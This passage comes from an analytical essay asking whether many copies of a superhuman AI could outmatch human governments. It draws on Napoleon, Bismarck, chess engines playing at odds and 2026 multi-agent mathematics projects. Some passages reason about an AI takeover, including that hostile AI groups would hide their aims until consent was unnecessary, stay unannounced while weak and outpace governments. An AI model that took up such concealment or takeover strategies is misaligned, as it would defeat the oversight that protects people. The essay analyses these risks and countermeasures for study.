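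Other economists have challenged the claim that leaders affect growth more in autocracies than in democracies. *Leader Value Added* points out that autocrats such as Deng Xiaoping and Lee Kuan Yew have a reputation for fast growth, but this doesn't prove they caused it. Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, report that Easterly and Pennings found leaders' effects to be at least as large in democracies. In a different test, Berry and Fowler shuffled the order in which each country's leaders served, kept the length of each term the same, and checked whether the real order explained growth better than the shuffled ones. It did, and more so in autocracies. The same test showed clear effects for sports coaches but little evidence that chief executives affect company performance.

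An extra 2.1 points of growth a year makes a country about 23% richer after ten years than it would have been. If the relationship held for a leader three standard deviations above average, the economy would be twice as large as otherwise after about eleven years. That extrapolation isn't very reliable, especially for a superhuman leader, but an advantage that takes a decade to build up gives other countries time to notice. Jones and Olken found no unusual change in wars after leaders died, although wars are rare enough that they could have missed a change.

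### A hundred Napoleons

The Trachenberg Plan worked because the allies could tell which army Napoleon was leading, and because his other commanders were worse than he was. It would fail against a hundred Napoleons. Suppose French armies have an even chance of winning without him and five-to-one odds with him, as Hickman's estimate suggests. If the allies avoid Napoleon and fight two of his deputies, they can expect to win one of the two battles. If copies of Napoleon command three armies, the French have an 83% chance of winning each battle and a 58% chance of winning all three. The allies would have no weaker commander to attack, and killing or capturing one copy would achieve little.

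Copying would also solve the problem of succession. A trained AI model doesn't grow old, and a new copy can take over a negotiation with everything the last one knew. A Germany with a copy of Bismarck in every embassy might have kept the Reinsurance Treaty. But Bismarck lost his office because an emperor dismissed him, not because he died or forgot how to manage his alliances, and an emperor could have dismissed all the copies too. They would be safe from dismissal only if they held power in their own right, as Napoleon did.

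Copies could also fill the junior posts that mattered so much in the Union Army, but they might not inspire people as well as the best captains did. Dippel and Ferrara found that the most effective captains led by example and were more likely to die in battle, and an AI system with backups can't easily show that kind of courage.

Napoleon's opponents would still have had other ways to respond. The Russian strategy of 1812 didn't depend on where he was. A hundred copies of him would have had the same 600,000 men to feed, and the Russians could have retreated from all of them. More good generals would not have given France more soldiers, since it had only so many young men to conscript. Each battle against one copy would have taught the opponents something about the others, though the copies could have shared what they learned too.

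A hundred copies of Napoleon might also share his faults. In 1811 he said that he would be master of the world in five years and that only Russia remained. Copies with the same ambition and judgement would probably have agreed with him, and each might have wanted to be emperor. Bernadotte, who had served under Napoleon, met with the allies at Trachenberg, so shared experience did not guarantee loyalty. A society of AI copies would do better only if its members had a common purpose.

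Bismarck is an awkward precedent for an AI takeover because his success depended on limited aims. Austria found defeat in 1866 easier to accept because Prussia took none of its territory, and the other powers could tolerate a united Germany that seemed satisfied. Governments that expected AI specialists to take everything would have a much stronger reason to unite against them. The specialists would therefore have to hide their aims until they no longer needed anyone's consent.

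## Chess engines that start without a piece

Hickman had to estimate Napoleon's worth in soldiers from battles that differed in terrain, training and much else. That kind of estimate is much easier in chess. In an odds game, the stronger side starts without one or more pieces, so its skill has to make up for the missing material. Volunteers have adapted Leela Chess Zero (Leela), an open-source engine far stronger than any human, to play odds games online. By December 2025, the adapted versions had played more than a million of these games.

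Players usually count a pawn as 1 point, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9, so each side starts with 39 points, not counting the king. If a player who starts without one rook still wins, the difference in skill outweighed those 5 points.

### The Elo formula

An Elo rating predicts how well a player will score. If a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half, the expected score per game is

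*E* = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((*R*₂ − *R*₁)/400))

where *R*₁ is the player's rating and *R*₂ is the opponent's. Equal players each expect 50%. A player rated 200 points higher than the opponent expects 76%, and one rated 400 points higher expects 91%. On the scale of FIDE, the international chess federation, international masters are typically around 2400 and grandmasters 2500 or more, and the very best players have passed 2800.

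The formula can also be used in reverse to calculate a performance rating from a player's score and the opponents' average rating. The performance rating is the rating at which that score would have been expected.

### A rook down in Jerusalem

Nineteen players gathered at a chess club in Jerusalem on 29 November 2025 to play Leela over the internet. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* reports 31 games in which the engine started without a rook. Each human had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move. Leela took only seconds per move and played up to 12 games at once on a home computer with one graphics card. Prize money gave the players a reason to try hard, and the organisers made sure nobody consulted another engine.

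Leela won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5 against players with an average rating of 2166. Its performance rating follows in four steps:

1. 18 wins and 8 draws make 22 points out of 31, or 71%.
2. Leela scored 22 points and its opponents 9, a ratio of 2.44.
3. 400 × log₁₀(2.44) is about 155.
4. 2166 + 155 = 2321.

Leela without a rook played about as well as a human rated 2321 with all the pieces. This estimate is based on only 31 games, so the margin of error is wide, roughly 2220 to 2460. The true figure may be towards the top of that range, because 12 of the 17 players who faced rook odds were aged 12 to 23, and young players are often better than their ratings suggest.

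The same handicap weakens Leela much less in blitz, where each player typically has three minutes plus two seconds a move. In 59 blitz games at rook odds against grandmasters from the world's top 50, with an average rating of 2714, Leela won 39, drew 11 and lost 9. That 75% score gives Leela a performance rating of 2909, 195 points above its opponents' average.

These two figures allow a rough estimate of how many rating points a rook is worth. Stockfish 14, another leading engine, has an estimated rating of 3549. If Leela is about as strong with all its pieces, playing without a rook lowers its rating by about 1,200 points in slow chess but only about 640 in blitz. Engine ratings don't translate exactly to the human scale, so the difference between slow chess and blitz is more reliable than either estimate.

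More thinking time helps the weaker side because Leela wins mainly by setting traps. The project's account of the Jerusalem games describes complicated tactics that a master can usually spot with enough time. Leela didn't use the longer time limit, so the comparison measures how much the extra time helped the humans alone. This matters for the many-geniuses argument because AI systems that think much faster than people would in effect force them to play blitz. A government with months to respond would be more like the players in Jerusalem.

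The exchange rate also depends on how good the weaker player is. Larry Kaufman, the grandmaster who runs the odds engines, has estimated that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to an international master, 600 to a player rated 1800, and perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old. A beginner is likely to lose the extra knight within a few moves. Armies and factories may likewise be worth much less to a government that uses them badly.

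### Matches against grandmasters

| Leela starts without | Opponent | Time for each human | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A knight | Joel Benjamin | 60 minutes + 30 seconds a move | 3.5 out of 8 |
| A knight | Hikaru Nakamura | 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | 14 out of 16 |
| A rook | Hikaru Nakamura | 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | 9.5 out of 14 |
| A queen (opponent without a knight) | Jeffery Xiong | 3 minutes + 1 second a move | 14 out of 34 |

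Benjamin, a former United States champion rated 2473, had advised the IBM team whose computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) announced the match as the first with a slow time limit in which Leela started each game without a knight. Benjamin won the first two games but none of the other six. Blass (2025), in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, quotes Kaufman, who explained Leela's improvement by saying that after the first day the operators let it examine 30,000 positions a move instead of 20,000, but admitted that the improvement might be a coincidence. Even with the higher limit, Leela needed only about a second and a half for each move.

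Nakamura, one of the best blitz players in the world, won the first of his 16 games at knight odds but later lost ten in a row. This was still a good result by the standards of his peers. *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (Kaufman, 2025) reports that players in the world's top 50 had scored only 4% in 80 earlier games against the same version and won none. Kaufman thought a time control of ten minutes plus five seconds a move would make the match roughly even for Nakamura. Two months later Nakamura tried rook odds and was surprised to lose again, according to *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025).

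In March 2026, Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to beat Leela over 30 consecutive blitz games at queen-for-knight odds. Leela started without its queen and the human without a knight, a disadvantage for Leela that would normally be a reason to resign. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that grandmasters and international masters played more than 400 games at the time limit under which a player finally won the challenge. Only Xiong, whose blitz rating was over 2700, beat Leela, by 20 to 14. He had a losing record on his first day and said that practice against the queen-odds version had helped. The runner-up lost 32 to 25, and nobody else came close.

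Christopher Whittington, a veteran chess programmer, thinks such results prove little because players make silly mistakes too easily in blitz. In the discussion *Queen for Knight challenge* (Whittington, 2026), he asked for games of at least half an hour. Kaufman replied that long games make cheating harder to detect and that few titled players would take part for a small prize, but he agreed that Leela would perform several hundred points worse with longer time limits. Whittington is right that blitz exaggerates what Leela can do, but the Jerusalem players had 90 minutes each and most of them still lost.

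### How the engine wins

An ordinary engine looks for the move that works best against perfect replies. This works poorly when the engine is a rook down, because every move then loses against perfect replies. It needs to find the move a human is most likely to answer badly.

Leela learns from practice games which mistakes people tend to make when they have extra material. In Kaufman's *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, the developers describe training each new network on 100,000 to 500,000 games. One side plays without a piece, and the other is usually a network trained to imitate humans.

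Training alone left a strange problem. When Leela searched beyond a certain point, it found the replies that refuted its own traps, stopped setting them, and played worse. Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, introduced a way to make the imagined opponent stay fallible. Whenever the opponent is to move in the engine's calculations, the engine explores the possible replies normally for a fixed number of visits, *N*. After that it stops revising its expectations and chooses each reply with probability

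*n* ÷ *N*

where *n* is how many of those first *N* visits went to that reply. Suppose that *N* is 50, and that 30 of those visits went to a natural-looking blunder and 20 to the correct defence. However much longer the engine calculates, it will go on assuming a 60% chance of the blunder, while it keeps improving its own moves.

Joshi tested both kinds of search at queen odds against a fixed opponent:

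| Positions searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

The change added about 150 rating points against humans online. Extra search helped the ordinary engine only up to a point, but an engine with a more realistic model of its opponent kept improving. The ordinary engine assumes that its opponent will always respond perfectly. AI strategists who assumed the same of governments might give up on plans that would have worked.

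Leela keeps as many pieces on the board as it can. Lichess's *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* shows it retreating a knight to a worse square rather than exchanging it, and choosing pawn structures that few people have experience with. In the queen-for-knight games, it often closed the position so that the human could not see how to make progress without giving material back. The games that humans won lasted more than 70 moves on average.

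Humans win by exchanging pieces. At queen odds they start with 39 points against 30, an advantage of 30%. If both sides exchange all their knights and bishops, the count becomes 27 against 18, an advantage of 50%, and fewer pieces are left to set traps with. All five human wins in Jerusalem came from simplifying into a winning endgame. Even so, nobody won with an accuracy below 97% on the chess site Lichess's scale, which compares a player's moves with Stockfish's. Some players lost with 90% to 92%.

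Playing for a draw was an easier way to avoid losing. In the discussion below Kaufman's post about Nakamura, an amateur reported drawing five of 14 games at rook odds. In two of these draws, the amateur locked the pawns together and moved the king back and forth for dozens of moves while Leela failed to break through. Leela also tends to accept a draw if it is still far behind. People facing a hostile group of AI systems might likewise find it much easier to contain the group than to defeat it, and containment would be enough to keep the group from being intractable.

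### An ordinary player against Stockfish

Odds games once seemed to be evidence against the many-geniuses argument. *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, by titotal, was a reply to the AI safety communicator Robert Miles, who had compared a war with a superhuman AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster. titotal's estimated rating was about 1100, which gave a roughly 1 in 1.3 million chance of beating Stockfish 14 with equal pieces. But titotal won nine games out of ten when Stockfish had no queen, and two out of four when it had no bishops. When Stockfish was missing a rook, titotal needed about 50 games to get one win, because the extra rook usually stays in its corner until late in the game.

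titotal concluded that there is always some shortage of resources that intelligence can't overcome. This is true, but Stockfish was a poor test of where that point lies. It had no special training for odds games and played as if titotal would find the best replies. Leela's developers say that a human now needs to be close to international master strength just to break even in blitz when Leela has no queen. titotal might well lose most games against that version, though a longer time limit would help.

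Special training greatly improved Leela's results within a year. In March 2024, Leela without such training scored 1.5 out of 6 at knight odds against the grandmaster David Navara, with three minutes plus two seconds a move. In December 2024, a specialised version scored 8 out of 10 under the same conditions against Awonder Liang, who had almost the same rating. By the Elo formula, that is an improvement of about 430 points, although so few games give only a rough figure. In longer games, with 15 minutes plus 10 seconds a move, *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) reports 14 wins, 2 draws and 2 losses against another grandmaster. The older engine Komodo had only 3 wins, 8 draws and 10 losses in its matches at that time control.

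No amount of training has made material irrelevant. In the discussion of *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, someone who had played perhaps 15 ordinary games of chess described beating Leela after about ten attempts when it played without its knights and bishops. Leela had only a queen and two rooks besides its king and pawns, so it had few ways to cause trouble, and after some exchanges a near-beginner could check its possible moves one by one.

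The article draws the opposite lesson, that playing Leela is a good corrective for people who think structural advantages usually beat intelligence. It also says the online results probably favour Leela. People who start winning tend to stop or choose a harder handicap, and many play too fast because Leela does.

### From the chessboard to the world

Both lessons depend on how large the real handicap would be. A missing rook is about an eighth of a player's material. A group of AI specialists with no army, factories or territory would be missing far more, and titotal points out that the group would also rely on humans for electricity and servers. If people discovered the group early, its position would be much closer to Leela's without knights and bishops than to Leela's without a single rook.

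But people might not discover a hostile AI early. In chess, both players see the whole board and know that the game has started. One commenter on titotal's essay objected that a hostile AI would not announce itself while it was weak, so finding it would already be a contest of intelligence. titotal accepts that secrets, new technology and betrayal favour the more intelligent side. Leela also has to wait for its turn, whereas a group that thinks faster could act several times before a government acted once.

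Leela benefits more from practice than AI specialists would. It can play hundreds of thousands of training games under the same rules as the real game. Nobody can rehearse taking over the world against real governments, and a simulation would be only as good as its model of how they behave. Human chess players benefit from repetition too. A player writing on Lichess describes beating Leela by patient trial and error in sharp openings, but a government that lost to a hostile AI might not be able to try again.

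Chess players also can't bring in help. The Jerusalem organisers had to ban engines because a club player with an extra rook and a copy of Stockfish should beat Leela easily. The case on persuasion and crisis games returns to humans with AI advisers. Chess pieces can't change sides either, as the Tlaxcalans did when they joined Cortés. AI specialists could gain from recruiting allies, but their opponents could also form a coalition, as Napoleon's opponents did.

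Even superhuman players have blind spots. *Man and machine* (McShane, 2025) describes an April 2025 game in which Stockfish rated its position against Leela an almost certain win. Leela drew by giving up its queen to build a fortress, an arrangement of pieces that the other side cannot break into. McShane notes that humans can easily see this kind of fortress. Similarly, people might sometimes notice a flaw in a plan that a society of AI copies had missed.

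The biggest difference is that chess limits players to a fixed set of legal moves. Leela can't build a new rook, while AI specialists could reduce their handicap during the contest by buying computers, earning money or inventing a new weapon. Their opponents could also do things that chess doesn't allow, such as cutting off the power to the data centre.

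## Teams of AI agents in mathematics, 2026

Leela plays alone, so its results are not evidence about whether many AI experts can work together. In 2026, mathematics became the first field where people could watch something like this happen. Within a few months, teams of a few dozen to 10,000 AI agents (models that use software tools and work for long periods without help) solved a famous open problem about fluids and rewrote two enormous proofs so that a computer could check every step. Each project took at most 24 days.

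### What the teams did

Proofs written for people skip steps that an expert can fill in. Formalising a proof means writing it out in full in a programming language such as Lean, which checks the logic mechanically. Fermat's Last Theorem, that no positive integers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2, was a famous target for formalisation. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof ran to 129 pages, and mathematicians expected formalising it to take years. In September 2026, Anthropic published a complete formal version that dozens of copies of Claude had written in 11 days. It has 13 million lines, over five times as many as Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean. The agents' only mathematical help during the work was an occasional instruction from one researcher, Tianyi Peng, such as to finish a particular theorem soon.

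The classification of finite simple groups has a much longer proof. It lists the basic building blocks of finite groups, which are collections of transformations such as the 24 rotations of a cube. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills roughly 15,000 pages. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company's staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days and produced 43.1 million lines of Lean. People played a larger part here than in the Fermat project. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 31 contributors, who gave the agents an initial blueprint based on 139 papers and books. The team had to resolve 34 noteworthy discrepancies with the published record, including a flaw that forced it to use a different argument.

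Both projects checked theorems that mathematicians already accepted. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a new result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down. An internal OpenAI system proved that it can, and OpenAI published a Lean version of the proof. The work took 10,000 agents and 88 hours, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026). VentureBeat reported that OpenAI could not rule out having benefited from a researcher's private data in Codex, its coding tool, so some of the ideas may have come from a person.

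| Project (2026) | Kind of work | Agents | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem, September | Formalising a known proof | Dozens | 11 days |
| Navier–Stokes, September | Solving an open problem | 10,000 | 88 hours |
| Finite simple groups, October | Formalising a known proof | Dozens | 24 days |
| Fermat's Last Theorem again, November | Reproducing the September result | 1,000 | 28.7 hours |

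An OpenAI model had already disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once, about 45% of them with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Three papers were retracted because of a sign error, and none of them had Lean code.

### Yes-men on servers

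In his 2025 essay *The Einstein AI model*, Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, expected "a country of yes-men on servers" instead of a country of geniuses. He had been an excellent student but a mediocre researcher, and he thought AI developers were building the same kind of mind. He argued that exams reward answers to known questions, while breakthroughs come from people who question what everyone believes, as Copernicus did. He also complained that AI models had all of humanity's knowledge in memory but had never connected unrelated facts to produce new knowledge.

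That last complaint is out of date. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel points out that AI systems now make mathematical discoveries by connecting ideas in just this way, and have produced hundreds of important results.

But Wolf had set a higher bar for genius. In mathematics, he wanted to see AI connect unrelated fields and propose a fruitful new area of research. He was "quite convinced" that AI would soon find a more elegant proof than the best mathematicians had, and he said in advance that this wouldn't count. By his standard, he may still be right. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees "very little evidence" that current systems can ask powerful questions. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician with a five-year grant to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, told reporters that Claude's version teaches us nothing about mathematics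 itself, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to ask powerful questions. This is a good reply for the many-geniuses argument, because much of winning a conflict is answering questions that someone has already asked, such as how to get a drone past a particular radar. Wolf's objection still has some force. On one reading of the German uranium project, excellent physicists went years without doing a calculation that would have taken a few days, because nobody told them to do it. AIs that only answer the questions they are given could miss a weapon for the same reason.

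### How the teams divide and check the work

Claude's early attempts at Fermat's Last Theorem failed. The agents made some progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. Peng solved this by moving them to Prove2Me, a platform he had designed with colleagues at Columbia University. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia laboratory involved, describes its main idea as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by proofs. The work went roughly like this:

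1. An agent that found a statement too hard to prove split it into smaller ones.
2. Other agents looked up which unproved statements were ready to work on and chose one.
3. They searched plain-language descriptions of earlier theorems for anything they could reuse.
4. They wrote each proof in its own file, so that many agents could work without changing the same text.
5. Lean checked the proof, and the other agents could then build on it.

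For a second attempt, Anthropic took away both Prove2Me and the researcher. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of one lead agent and 999 helpers. Anthropic told the lead to divide up the problem and the helpers to expect work from it, but gave them no other instructions on how to organise themselves. The agents used an ordinary shared database to claim tasks, leave notes and record finished work. The team finished in 28.7 hours, used a third as many tokens as the first team, and wrote a proof one-seventh as long.

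The second team, with 1,000 agents, was nine times as fast as the first, with a few dozen, but it also had a newer model, a list of 60 statements to prove on the way, and 47 lemmas (minor theorems) that the first team had already proved. Its agents also seem to have been less busy. The first team wrote about 6 billion tokens in 11 days (6,300 a second), and the second wrote about 2 billion in 28.7 hours (19,000 a second). If "dozens" means about 50, the second team had 20 times as many agents but wrote only three times as fast. Many of them were probably waiting for Lean or for one another, although a slower model could also explain part of the difference.

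The last step, checking, is the main reason such large teams can work. The first Fermat proof relies on 29,500 intermediate theorems. If each had even a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an unnoticed error, the chance that all were right would be only about 5%. Because Lean rejects a faulty proof before anyone builds on it, an agent can use another agent's theorem without reading the proof.

Lean doesn't check whether a team has proved the theorem it was supposed to prove. For the Fermat proof, Anthropic used a separate program to confirm that the final statement matched the one in Mathlib. Xena recommends further tests whenever AI has written the Lean code.

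### Which tasks gain from more agents

Several studies compare teams of agents with the same agents working separately. Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, let agents share a folder of files but gave them no roles. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles, a team of agents did as well as four times as many agents working alone, and the advantage grew with the size of the team. Teams could reliably solve some tasks that no single agent could. With the model used in the study, even the best team solved only about 8% of the puzzles.

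On another task, a team of four agents compressed a program that recognises handwritten digits to 1,957 bytes. The best of four separate agents managed 3,160, and the previous record was 2,461. But Park and colleagues found that separate agents may do better when computing power is short or when there is no clear measure of progress. The second condition is important for the many-geniuses argument because diplomats and strategists rarely have a measure of progress as clear as a byte count.

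Searching for software flaws also suits large teams, since one agent's failure to find a flaw doesn't spoil the others' work. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 45 agents with a shared forum found 266 flaws in 15 open-source projects, while separate agents, using about a quarter as many tokens, found 21. The team's advantage came largely from being free to search anywhere. In the parts of the code that the separate agents had to search, the two methods found about the same number of flaws per token. The team's agents did build their own tools and specialise in particular kinds of flaw, as the many-geniuses argument predicts.

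The same researchers had teams of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a fantasy game, which required the agents to fit their work together. As the teams grew, a smaller share of the agents' changes made it into the finished program. The decline was steepest for two older models, whose teams of 80 proposed 876 and 980 changes but left most of them unresolved. Agents running two newer models avoided conflicts mainly by staying out of each other's files. Only agents running the newest model, Sonnet 5, shared files extensively and still combined most of their work. All the games were bad, and assigning roles or appointing a chief executive made little difference.

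Copies also tend to make the same choices. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of the code the same name. When Anthropic asked another team to build something impressive, over half the agents chose one of the same two projects, and those with similar projects ran into similar problems. In a third experiment, agents sharing a job queue sent it 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117. These results support the earlier calculation that a million similar advisers may be worth only about ten independent ones.

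In another experiment, groups of four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts known to all four favoured the wrong option, but each agent also knew something that pointed to the right one. A single agent with all the facts almost always chose correctly. With most models, groups did so only 17% to 36% of the time, because agents didn't share what only they knew or gave way to the apparent consensus. A society of specialists would constantly be in this position, because each member knows things the others don't.

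Groups of Claude Mythos 5, the strongest model in the test, got about 85% right, so better models may largely overcome the problem. Better instructions alone are unlikely to solve it. In *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*, Meiklejohn (2026) reviews research on why teams of agents fail and concludes that failures between agents are the hardest to fix, because the agents misjudge what the others need to know.

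### How much 50 million researchers add up to

Economists have a simple way to describe crowding in research. If *N* people work on the same problem, their output compared with that of one person is

*Y* = *N*^*λ*

where *λ* (lambda) is usually below 1, because people duplicate one another's work and get in each other's way. Economists call this "stepping on toes". If *λ* is 0.5, four researchers achieve twice as much as one, and 50 million achieve about 7,000 times as much.

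*Import AI 475* (Clark, 2026) reports Ord's estimates of *λ* for AI agents. A team of four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total as a single agent to reach the same result, so each agent wrote half as many and the team could finish in half the time. Doubling the speed with four agents means *λ* is 0.5. More generally, Ord found that ten times as many agents are worth three to five times as much, which puts *λ* between about 0.5 and 0.7.

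| *λ* | 1,000 agents count as | 50 million agents count as |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32 | 7,000 |
| 0.7 | 126 | 245,000 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 50 million |

The figure of 7,000 makes the country of geniuses look smaller than it would be. It means 7,000 times the output of one researcher, and 7,000 people working together would produce less than that because the same discount applies to them. At *λ* = 0.5, a field with 50,000 human researchers produces only about 224 times as much as one researcher. Fifty million AI researchers of equal ability would outnumber them a thousand to one and produce about 32 times as much.

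Specialisation reduces the loss, because people working on unrelated problems don't duplicate each other's work. If the 50 million split into 1,000 teams of 50,000, each with its own problem, each team counts as 224 researchers and together they count as 224,000. The discount doesn't apply to speed. Researchers who think ten times faster get up to ten times as much done, but less if they spend time waiting.

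Problems may also get harder as researchers solve the easy ones. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors, provides much better evidence of this than the commenter PhilGoetz's poorly supported estimate of falling output per scientist. Doubling the density of computer chips on the usual schedule took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Across the American economy, research productivity was halving about every 13 years.

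As a rough calculation, suppose that a society of AI researchers raises research output 32-fold overnight, and that research productivity halves with each 13 years' worth of progress at the old pace. The first 13 years' worth would take about 7 months, the next 14 months, and the one after that 28 months. Progress would slow quickly, but anyone competing with the AI researchers would still face 26 years' worth of progress in less than two years. This assumes that experiments and factories could keep up, which the next case examines.

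Copies of a model start with the same knowledge, so a new member needs no training, and they can read each other's notes in seconds. This should raise *λ*, and it is a reason to doubt that human teams are a good guide to AI teams. But Ord's estimates already come from AI agents, so they include whatever advantage copies had at the time. Ord had hoped for lower estimates, because a high *λ* makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, more likely.

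The estimates could rise further as agents get better at working together. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicted that developers would train agents to cooperate instead of relying on elaborate instructions. Lin (2026), in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, compared old and new teams of agents that each built a database program from scratch, and found that better coordination gave similar quality at a fraction of the cost. Ethan Mollick, who studies and teaches management, calls organising work "just one more thing AI can learn to do" in *The Dot and the Swarm* (2026), and admits he was wrong to think that people would need a long time to work out how to organise agents.

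The futurist Ramez Naam (2026) is more sceptical. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, he accepts that more agents finish many jobs faster, but argues that they add much less ability to solve harder problems, and that these gains may soon stop. If he is right, *N*^*λ* is an overestimate, because a million researchers may never solve a problem that is too hard for each of them alone. Park and colleagues' teams did solve tasks that defeated every single agent, but their largest team had 33 members, so this is weak evidence about a million. Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay on his blog, wasn't sure how much this limit mattered while the underlying models kept improving so quickly.

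### Why mathematics suits AI teams

Mathematics is about as favourable a field as AI teams could have. A computer can check the answer, a failed attempt uses only computing time, and nobody has to build anything. Agents can try thousands of approaches and discard all but one. Developers can also use the same automatic checks to train the next model. Mathematics also has no opponent who adapts, whereas a military plan that works once may fail the next time because the enemy has learned from it.

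Diplomacy has almost none of these advantages. A negotiator can ask other experts whether a threat will work, but the only real test is to make the threat, and the negotiator may not be able to take it back. A thousand AI diplomats could write a thousand proposals in a minute without knowing which was best. Weapons design falls in between, since engineers can test some designs in simulation but must build others to test them.

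Even in mathematics, only some work is easy to check. Patel notes that AI has made the most progress on such work, including finding counterexamples, and less on developing new theories. Feedback on conceptual breakthroughs can be too slow for developers to train a model on. In an interview, Patel and Grant Sanderson, who makes popular mathematics videos, discussed how it can take a century to find out whether a breakthrough was worthwhile.

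### Whether other fields will follow

In November 2026, Patel announced that the results in mathematics had helped change his mind about how soon superintelligence would arrive. Earlier in the year he would have said it was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

Patel's argument depends on AI research being even better suited to these systems than mathematics is. Mathematicians want to understand why a result is true, so a long list of settled conjectures is of limited use to them. AI companies mainly want to know whether a new method makes training cheaper or the model smarter, which they can measure, and they don't much mind if nobody understands why it works. Patel therefore expects persistence and a wide knowledge of neighbouring fields to achieve a great deal in AI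 research. If that research speeds up as he expects, the resulting models would become experts in fields where progress is harder to measure.

That last step is the most doubtful, because a model that is better at improving AI still needs some way to learn whether its diplomacy is any good. Patel himself doesn't think success at well-defined problems carries over easily to ordinary work. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) replies to a reader who used AI every day at work and objected that it was far less capable than the essay implied. He agrees that current models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive. He thinks it is "totally wrong" to look at a system like GPT-6 and assume it can automate all office work.

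The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), he gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will make AI better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo, who debated him and who wrote the essay on the conquistadors, puts that chance at over 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. His predictions for 2027 include AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and robots that can fold laundry at roughly human speed.

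## Where AI research meets laboratories and factories

The AI teams that formalised Fermat's Last Theorem never had to wait for deliveries, but a group of AI specialists trying to turn knowledge into power would. They would also have to wait for chemical reactions, building work and other people, and thinking faster wouldn't shorten any of these waits. Some steps also have to happen in order, because an engineer can't fix a flaw before the test that reveals it is over. These delays give other people time to notice what the group is doing and stop it.

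### What limits intelligence

This objection comes partly from the person who made the country of geniuses famous. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay about the benefits of AI, rejects the idea that superhuman AI would transform the world within days. He also rejects the opposite idea, that real-world limits would leave it with little to add. His comparison is with an air force, which gains little from more pilots once it has run out of planes. He lists five things that could hold back even a very intelligent AI:

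1. The speed of the outside world. Cells, animals, machines and people respond at their own pace, and many experiments depend on the results of earlier ones.
2. The need for data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them.
3. Inherent complexity. Even a very powerful AI could predict a chaotic system only slightly further ahead than today's computers can.
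4. Human constraints. Laws, clinical trial rules and people's habits slow down many useful technologies.
5. Physical laws. Nothing travels faster than light, and a chip can hold only so many transistors before it becomes unreliable.

A hostile group would ignore some human constraints, such as waiting for a regulator's approval. But unlike honest researchers, it couldn't openly explain why it wanted a building, a power connection or a shipment of unusual equipment.

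Amodei thinks these limits would heavily restrict what intelligence can achieve at first, but he expects it to be used to get around most of them over time, except the laws of physics. Scientists might, for example, learn from cells in a dish what they now learn from live animals, or build better instruments to collect missing data.

### The arithmetic of waiting

The formula used earlier for the country of geniuses, which gives the overall speedup when only part of a project gets faster, is called Amdahl's law. It implies that if a fraction *p* of a project's time can't be shortened, even infinitely fast thinking makes the project only 1 ÷ *p* times faster.

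Suppose that a ten-year programme consists of eight years of thinking, one year of tests and one year of construction. A fifth of the time can't be hurried, so the ceiling is a fivefold speed-up. If better design also makes half of the tests unnecessary, the ceiling rises to 6.7:

| | Thinking (years) | Tests | Construction | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human researchers | 8 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
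| Thinking 10 times faster | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Infinitely fast thinking | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 10 times faster, half the tests | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.3 | 4.3 |
| Infinitely fast, half the tests | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 6.7 |

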